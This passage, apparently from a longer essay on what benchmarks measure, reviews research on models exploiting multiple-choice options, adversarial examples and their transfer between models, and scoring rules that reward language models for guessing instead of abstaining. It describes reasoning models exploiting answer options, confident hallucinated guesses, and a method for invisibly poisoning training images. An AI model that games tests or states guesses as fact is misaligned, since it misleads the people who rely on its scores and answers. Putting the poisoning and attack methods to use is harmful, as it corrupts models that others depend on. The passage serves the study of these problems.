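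Cao and colleagues' tool is much stricter. It shuffles the options four times and flags an item if a model picks the right answer at least twice without seeing the question. Random guessing would flag 26% of four-option items. With 17 models, the tool will probably discard many sound items, so the lower scores on the remaining items don't measure how much the models relied on shortcuts.

A more direct test keeps the question and hides the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two formats for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Suppose a model answers a share A of the questions correctly in its own words. If it guessed at random on the others, its score with k options would be A + (1 − A)/k. Raman and colleagues measure how much its actual multiple-choice score, M, exceeds that:

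$$E = M - \left(A + \frac{1-A}{k}\right)$$

A model that scores 60% when it answers in its own words should score 70% with four options if it guesses on the questions it can't answer. If it scores 80%, then E, the gap between the actual and expected scores, is 10 points, and the model must have used the options. It could have spotted an odd one out or tried each option in an equation, so we can't tell from E how it used them.

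Researchers can identify the cue with contrast pairs, in which they change one thing in an item and check whether the model's answer changes or stays the same as it should. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, it wrongly chose the bottle. To test whether the model also picks the odd one out when it can see the question, researchers could keep the original options and ask which object keeps food cold. If it still answered "car engine", it would be using the shortcut.

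Changing the background does the same for images, as in the cow example. But these tests are proxies too. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared benchmarks that rank methods for stopping models from relying on such cues. The best method on Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another of the benchmarks. They recommend choosing the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand.

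Researchers can also plant a shortcut and measure its effect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with most of the negative training reviews in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples carried this cue, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 49.0% on ordinary reviews, compared with 93.2% when trained without it. A different cue, a speaker label in front of each review, did much less damage to the other model, Gemma. Singh could still easily detect the label in Gemma's internal activity, so a model can represent a cue without depending on it.

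Even if today's models don't use a shortcut, later ones may. A co-author of Chandak's study, writing as shash42, argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will try many ways of raising the score and eventually find the easiest. The post advises benchmark creators to train a model on their own benchmark before release and see what it learns. This argument fits the evidence on training and selection, but it is a prediction about what developers' methods will find and has to be checked for each benchmark.

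### Larger models

Larger models usually do better when a shortcut stops working, but they don't necessarily rely on shortcuts less. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with a larger model that had first trained on 300 million other images. Accuracy on pixelated images rose from 19.7% to 55.5%, and the standard deviation across copies of the model fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. On images with altered contrast, accuracy also rose sharply, but the standard deviation grew from 0.8 points to 1.9.

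On multiple-choice language tests, Raman and colleagues found that large models that could reason after seeing the options were especially good at exploiting them. When models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they answered in their own words. Reasoning can also make a model depend more on the question. When GPT-5 Mini and two other models answered SuperGPQA items immediately, they scored nearly as well without the question as with it. The gap between the two scores was noticeably wider when they reasoned first.

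A more capable model is better at both the intended task and finding clues in the options, so size alone doesn't determine whether it will do the task or rely on the clues. The largest language models in these comparisons date from 2025, and the results may not hold for the largest models of late 2026.

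## Adversarial examples: patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Image models can learn patterns that nobody can see, as well as ones that people can see once they are pointed out, such as the grass behind a cow. The invisible patterns are one explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. For example, a model may correctly identify a photograph of a dog but confidently call it an aeroplane after a change too small for a person to notice.

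An attacker can find such a change by calculating how each pixel affects the model's error, moving every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeating this while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Researchers tended to treat the resulting mistakes as malfunctions caused by overfitting or by the huge number of directions in which an image can vary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) instead attributed them to patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over any other equally predictive pattern. If photographs contain such imperceptible patterns, the model will use them too, and its test score will rise because the test photographs contain the same patterns.

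This problem is harder to fix than the one with the cows. Someone who knows about the grass can photograph cows on beaches, but nobody can balance a collection for a pattern they have never noticed. The pattern may also be a real property of cows, and then models that use it would score well even on a perfectly collected benchmark.

### A thousand faint features

A small example, adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), shows how this can happen. A model has to work out a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from 1,001 numbers:

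$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.9\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.1\end{cases} \qquad x_j = 0.05\,y + z_j \quad (j = 2, \dots, 1001)$$

Each $z_j$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The first number is a clear feature that gives the right label 90% of the time. The others are so faint that the sign of any one of them is right only 52% of the time, but there are a thousand of them. Their sum is 50y on average, and its noise has a standard deviation of √1000, or about 31.6. The sign of the sum is therefore right with probability

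$$\Phi\left(\frac{50}{31.6}\right) = \Phi(1.58) \approx 0.94$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. A model that combines the clear feature and the faint ones in the best possible way is right 97% of the time. Of these three rules, the one that uses only the clear feature gets the lowest test score.

Now suppose an attacker shifts every faint feature by 0.1 against the label. This is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so no single value looks unusual. But each faint feature now averages −0.05y instead of 0.05y, and their sum predicts the label correctly only 6% of the time. The accuracy of the model that combines all the features falls from 97% to 17%. Shifting the clear feature by 0.1 as well only moves it from 1 to 0.9 (or from −1 to −0.9), so the rule that uses only that feature is still right 90% of the time.

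The shifts do this damage because they all push the sum toward the wrong label. If the attacker moved each faint feature by 0.1 in a random direction, the shifts would nearly cancel out and the sum would still be right about 94% of the time. Testing a model with random noise can therefore miss this weakness.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule avoids the problem. Let p be how often the clear feature is right and δ a rule's error rate on ordinary inputs. If the attacker can shift each feature by at least twice the faint features' average size, then

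$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.9, the fraction is 9, so a rule that is wrong on 3% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 27% of attacked ones. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data themselves.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some ρ > 0

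$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input, so that for some γ > 0

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, and "inf" means the lowest value any of those changes can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with γ = 0. It predicts the label in ordinary data, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

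In the example, the clear feature has a usefulness of 0.8, which falls to 0.7 under attack. Averaging the thousand faint features and rescaling the result gives a single feature with a usefulness of 0.85, which falls to −0.85 under attack. Ordinary training depends only on usefulness without an attack, and by that measure the non-robust averaged feature is better.

### Stripping the invisible patterns from a training set

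The example shows that such features are possible, but not that real photographs contain them. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether they do, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, deer and trucks.

They first tried to build a training set without non-robust features, using a model that had been through adversarial training, which makes a model better at withstanding small changes to its input. For each training photograph, they started from a different, randomly chosen photograph and adjusted its pixels until the robust model's internal description of it matched its description of the original. The new image kept the original's label. The patterns the robust model used were therefore still connected with the label, while any others came from the random starting image and were unrelated to the label. They then trained a new model on these images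 without adversarial training. As a control, they built a second set the same way, but with an ordinary model instead of the robust one.

They limit the size of an attack, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by only about 0.009.

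| Training images and method | Ordinary test images | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Stripped, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Control, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The training of the first and third models differed only in the images. Changing the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so at least part of the fragility comes from the data. But the third model is still far less robust than the second, and later researchers have disagreed about why.

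### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from non-robust features alone. They gave every training photograph the label of the next class in the list, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog". They also altered each photograph very slightly, until an ordinary model classified it as its new label. To a person, the labels in the resulting training set are wrong, since clear pictures of cats are labelled "deer", and so on.

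They trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. The model got 43.7% right, where guessing would get 10%. If it had learned what deer look like to people, it would have labeled real deer "dog", because every picture of a deer in its training set had that label. Only 16.2% of its answers followed this shifted pattern. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained information about deer that also applies to unaltered photographs. If they had only exploited a glitch in the first model, the second would have learned nothing about real deer from them.

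In another version, each photograph got a random new label, so its visible content was unrelated to the label. The new model scored 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

The random version is weaker evidence, despite its higher score. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that altering an image towards "deer" may also add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a typical colour, which a model could learn from when nothing else predicts the label. A simple model limited to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random version. After training on the shifted version, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leaked robust features can't explain that version's 43.7%.

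Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the shifted experiment with alterations made for a robust model. The new model got 5.8% of ordinary photographs right, and 65.5% of its answers followed the shifted labels. It had learned from the visible content because no strong invisible pattern was available.

The basic result has held up, though the numbers depend on how the experiment is run. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, capped how much each colour value could change, rather than the overall change, and got 23.7% with shifted labels. In that test, 40.4% of the model's answers followed the shifted labels, so the model relied more on the visible content than on the alterations.

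### Why one attack works on many models

An alteration made for one model often works on others that the attacker has never had access to. Such transfer is to be expected if the fragility comes from patterns in the data, but would be surprising if it came only from accidents in the training of a particular model. In the thousand-feature example, two teams that collect separate samples will both find that the faint features correlate with the label, and will both train models that add them up, so the same shift of 0.1 causes errors in both models.

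To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on the shifted-label images, which they had made using a single ordinary network. The kinds that learned most from those images were also the kinds that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. We would expect this if some kinds of network tend to pick up the same invisible patterns as the first one.

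Transfer makes the weakness easier to exploit, because an attacker who can't inspect a company's model can train a substitute on similar data, find alterations that fool it, and try them on the real one. In Nakkiran's experiments, standard alterations aimed at a particular wrong class produced that answer in a newly trained copy of the model 52.1% of the time under one kind of limit on their size and 82.5% under another.

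An attacker could also use these patterns to corrupt training. Nakkiran notes that the shifted-label experiment works in reverse. Someone who can make invisible changes to every training photograph, without changing the labels, should be able to make a model confuse the classes in a chosen way. A person who checked the training set would find nothing wrong with it. By this reasoning, the model would give the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 43.7% of photographs, the figure from the original experiment.

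### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary training looks for model settings θ that make the average error L as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for settings that make the error small after the worst allowed change:

$$\text{ordinary: } \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y; \theta)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

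In practice, the training program attacks the current model to find a damaging change to each example, adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered examples, and repeats. In the thousand-feature case, this produces a model that relies on the clear feature and is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack.

Choosing the set Δ means judging which changes ought not to matter. Researchers usually include all changes below a certain size, on the assumption that people wouldn't notice them. Tsipras and colleagues found signs that training models to resist these changes makes them rely on features more like the ones people use. When they made much larger changes to fool an ordinary model, people saw a noisy version of the original picture, whereas changes that fooled a robust model often made the picture look like the other class.

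But the size of a change is only a proxy for whether it matters to people. A photograph of a cow still shows a cow after a slight rotation, but the rotation can change nearly every pixel by a large amount and so fall outside Δ. Conversely, a change to a chest X-ray that is small enough to count as harmless could remove a faint shadow that a radiologist would want to see, and adversarial training would teach the model to ignore the difference. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right choice of Δ depends on the field. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran the CIFAR-10 experiments, agree in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the usual choices of Δ cover only a very small part of what models should withstand.

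### The price in ordinary accuracy

If a model gives up patterns that predict the label, it should make more mistakes on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models. Where an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture had a published score, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

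On CIFAR-10, the most robust model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, and 75.3% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps, the most robust model scores 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary model scores 91.0% on unaltered images. Differences in architecture explain some of these gaps, and the most recent of the robust models dates from 2024. Even so, more than a decade after researchers discovered adversarial examples, the best of these defences still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker makes changes that people would hardly notice.

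Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST's handwritten digits, and reduced it when data were plentiful. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that improves accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, compared with an earlier form of adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues construct a case in which one rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces a fragile rule that is just as accurate. The theorem about the thousand features therefore doesn't apply to every task, and nobody has shown how much of the accuracy now lost to adversarial training is unavoidable.

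Whether protection against attackers is worth the lost accuracy depends on the intended task. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, it would not be worth losing 8 points of accuracy. If people are trying to get banned images past a filter, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to T, and the model with the lower benchmark score may be the better choice.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

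Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not depend on patterns in the data. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one model while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting values, still give the right answer. These changes fooled the target model 98.6% of the time, but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained model only 0.8% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the resulting model classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. The changes apparently contained no usable information about the classes, so they are closer to bugs in a particular model.

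A network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns to learn. In another of Nakkiran's experiments, a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. An obvious rule solves this task and still works when the images are changed by very large amounts, and the network was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse almost any of its answers. Here the cause was overfitting, which doesn't raise test scores.

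Nakkiran also considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can invent a second that has the same value on every natural image but the opposite value on slightly altered copies. This second feature meets the definition of useful and non-robust, so every dataset formally has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that their definitions don't fully capture the intended idea. But the shifted-label experiment doesn't depend on those definitions, because invented features of this kind would not have helped the new model recognise real deer.

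Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean to attribute all adversarial examples to features. If some come from features that help with ordinary images, fixing every bug will still leave models vulnerable. This is enough for the argument about benchmarks, which requires only that an attacker can reverse some of the patterns that raise the score. It is still an open question how many adversarial examples come from features and how many from bugs.

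Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportions. They trained four more copies of the model under attack, starting from different random values, and recorded how much each alteration changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in average output between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies respond to the altered image much as they would to a member of the other class, so the attack has probably used a shared feature. A result near 0 means the attack works only on its target.

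Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the mixture depended on the strength of the attack. When the attacker could change each colour value by one step out of 255, 64% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three steps and 0.2% at eight steps, a common setting in research. Strong attacks on ordinary models therefore seem to rely almost entirely on features. This conclusion depends on the assumption that whatever the copies have in common comes from the data. A weakness that every network of this design shares for some other reason would also count as a feature.

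The two types seem to need different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps a model's error low when its internal values change slightly. The method cut the share of bug-like attacks at one step from 64% to 28%, but the change needed to manipulate a feature stayed at 0.013 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051.

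The same measure casts doubt on the experiment with the stripped images. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a model trained on stripped images was right only 2.0% of the time at eight steps, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. Most of the successful attacks on the first model used features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that a robust feature can be built out of many non-robust ones, which the new model can learn again. If that is correct, the method never fully removed the invisible patterns, and the table above understates how much of the fragility comes from the data.

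### Other kinds of training and a geometric explanation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether patterns that only help to predict labels should be called features. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, then trained models on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the model first learned from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches, and a simple classifier then used what it had learned. In all four, the robust images gave at least 79% of the accuracy that the original photographs gave. The non-robust images did well with labels, but that share fell to 31% in the worst of the other three.

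Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They had taken these features from a model trained with labels, which might explain why models trained in other ways made little use of them. But features taken from those other models didn't transfer well either. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between different kinds of training, so an attacker who builds a substitute model needs to know roughly how the target model was trained. None of this contradicts the shifted-label result, because a pattern that helps with little else can still raise accuracy on a labelled benchmark.

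Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, samples from this set varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. A set that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose sets varied in fewer directions tended to withstand attacks better, but even the most robust networks had sets that varied in far more directions than real photographs do.

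A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show which property causes the other, and the comparison with photographs probably exaggerates the difference from people, who can also recognise a cat in a grainy or oddly coloured picture. But the explanation is compatible with the one based on features. It also points to another omission in test scores, since a test set of photographs doesn't reward a model for being unsure about images that look like noise, which make up nearly all possible images.

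## Scoring rules that teach guessing and flattery

Most benchmarks for language models give "I don't know" no points, the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck, so it scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that says it doesn't know. This can happen even when every question is sound and the answer key is correct, because the scoring rule alone rewards the worse behaviour.

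Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It knows the answers to 60 questions and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets 10 of them right and 30 wrong on average, and scores 70. Anyone choosing by score would prefer the model that guesses, even though abstaining would have avoided the wrong answers.

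If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right is worth p points on average, and abstaining is worth 0, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance, is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues give a proof, which they call trivial, that this holds for every right-or-wrong grader that gives no credit for abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

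Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT did in earlier years. If an error costs L points, a guess is worth

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only from people who are more than t sure can therefore set the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. In the example, guessing now earns 60 + 10 − (30 × 3) = −20, while abstaining still earns 60. The items are the same in every row of this table:

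| Confidence threshold t | Penalty per error | Average score if the model guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

The right threshold depends on the intended task. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Since no single penalty suits every use, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. A model can then adjust how readily it answers, and the same model could be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will win under some penalties and one that guesses more will win under others, so the benchmark's creators decide the ranking when they choose the penalty.

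They also want these instructions added to benchmarks that developers already care about, and doubt that separate tests for hallucination will be enough. They compare hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly". A single test can be enough to remove that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on every benchmark where it used to guess.

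### Ten influential benchmarks

To see how common this problem is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, each of which combines existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. Nine of the ten grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a model that submits a broken patch gets the same zero as one that reports it couldn't find the fault, although a maintainer would probably prefer the report.

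The exception is WildBench, in which an AI grader rates replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under the grader's instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

The ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence rather than to represent the whole field. Some tests do credit abstention. In BBQ, for example, "not answerable" is often the correct choice. BBQ is part of the same HELM project, but it appears on a safety leaderboard rather than the one HELM lists first.

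Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from how often it is right. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

### One model under two rules

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how much a stated scoring rule changes a model's behaviour. They asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, first as written and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

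| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When a short instruction tells both models to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without the instruction came from abstaining and not from knowing less. GPT-5-mini had abstained on most of the questions, but with the instruction it answered nearly all of them, without further training.

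The researchers then looked at how scoring affects whether a developer would adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but with a penalty of one point per error, its average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A team that tracked only accuracy would have had reason to reject the method.

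When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The researchers used a different version for the zero penalty, which chose the better of the two answers and never abstained, so that result is less impressive.

### Penalties in use

Artificial Analysis, the firm that replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index, has built a benchmark that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Models are told to answer only if they are confident.

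They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get fully right:

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives it a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all the questions. Its net score was about −6, which is higher than GPT-5's despite its much lower accuracy.

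Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth, so a penalty can also give a good rank to a useless model.

Kalai and colleagues cite another net score, from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Artificial Analysis also runs a stricter test of legal work, developed with the company Harvey. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, work containing a material hallucination gets no credit on this test, even if it meets every other criterion.

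AA-Omniscience also counts towards the firm's main ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it 15% of the overall index, of which 10% is for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. We can apply those weights to the model that knows 60 answers out of 100:

$$\text{guessing: } 10(0.70) + 5(1-1) = 7 \qquad\qquad \text{abstaining: } 10(0.60) + 5(1-0) = 11$$

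Abstaining is now the better choice, even though accuracy has twice the weight. But another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that still counts only correct answers. A developer who wants to rank high on the index therefore has a reason to build a model that can tell when guessing is worthwhile, rather than one that is careful everywhere.

### Whether models have changed

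At first, newer models answered more questions correctly but seemed just as likely to guess. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It still led with a net score of 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, because it answered 54% of the questions correctly.

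In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* puts its hallucination rate at 86%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that it also ranked first on Artificial Analysis' overall index. One component of the index penalised false answers, but that wasn't enough to keep GPT-5.5 from the top, much as Kalai and colleagues had feared. Other developers' models were already more cautious, and Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of only 17% for a version of Grok 4.20.

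Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. But the change, which removed questions that had become too easy, lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain why the best score is now much higher.

The two leaders seem to have improved in different ways. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or is only partly right on the remaining 9% or so. When it doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time, and it leads mainly because of its extensive knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon almost never gives a wrong answer when it could abstain.

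A low hallucination rate on its own doesn't make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate in the current results, at 8%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a question in Māori to explain how this can happen. A small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know", but a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

The fall from 88% to 4% in Google's models is what we would expect if developers had responded to the new scoring, but the timing alone can't establish that they did. Customers also dislike false answers, so developers had reasons to reduce them regardless of how leaderboards scored them.

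### How much the incentive explains

Kalai and colleagues separately explain where hallucinations begin. A model can learn spelling in pretraining because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out that way. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, their theorem implies that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts, even if the data contain no errors. The theorem applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data, a property that later training can change. It extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, which had no notion of truth beyond the training documents. In that earlier framework, *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

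The argument about scoring is meant to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's expected score when answers are marked only right or wrong, and results on SimpleQA show that some models guess most of the time. The claim that they guess because of the scoring is an inference. OpenAI words its summary of the research carefully, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

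The incentive could plausibly lead to the behaviour in two ways. When developers select by score, a method that makes a model more cautious can lose out, as in the experiment with repeated answers. And if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero in reinforcement learning, training reinforces only correct answers, some of which will be lucky guesses. Researchers could isolate the effect by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a penalty for errors and one without, but Kalai and colleagues didn't do this. They reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. The charts fit their explanation but don't show which part of the training was responsible for the change.

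Other results suggest that changing the rule at test time isn't enough. GPT-5 had its 81% hallucination rate on a test with instructions to abstain unless it was confident. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with stated rules, all four models had negative average scores when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. The models may have learned a habit of answering that instructions don't fully override, or they may be bad at judging when they are right. The repeated-answer method's success suggests that they had some usable information about their uncertainty but didn't fully use it in a single answer.

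Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list misaligned evaluation as one of four sources of hallucination, along with limits on what any computer can calculate, flaws in the training data, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. They also argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In one proof, they take any list of models and construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question, which shows that no model can answer everything correctly. But the proof's definition of hallucination includes any output that differs from the correct answer, even "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they treat abstention as valid. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates,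 though it would be of little use as a chatbot.

Stated penalties also make a test less realistic because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely include a confidence threshold in their requests. A good answer may also fall between right, wrong and abstained. "I think it was 1987, but check" can be more useful than a date with no caveat or a refusal, but a simple three-way rule has no obvious way to score it.

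### Scores made from votes

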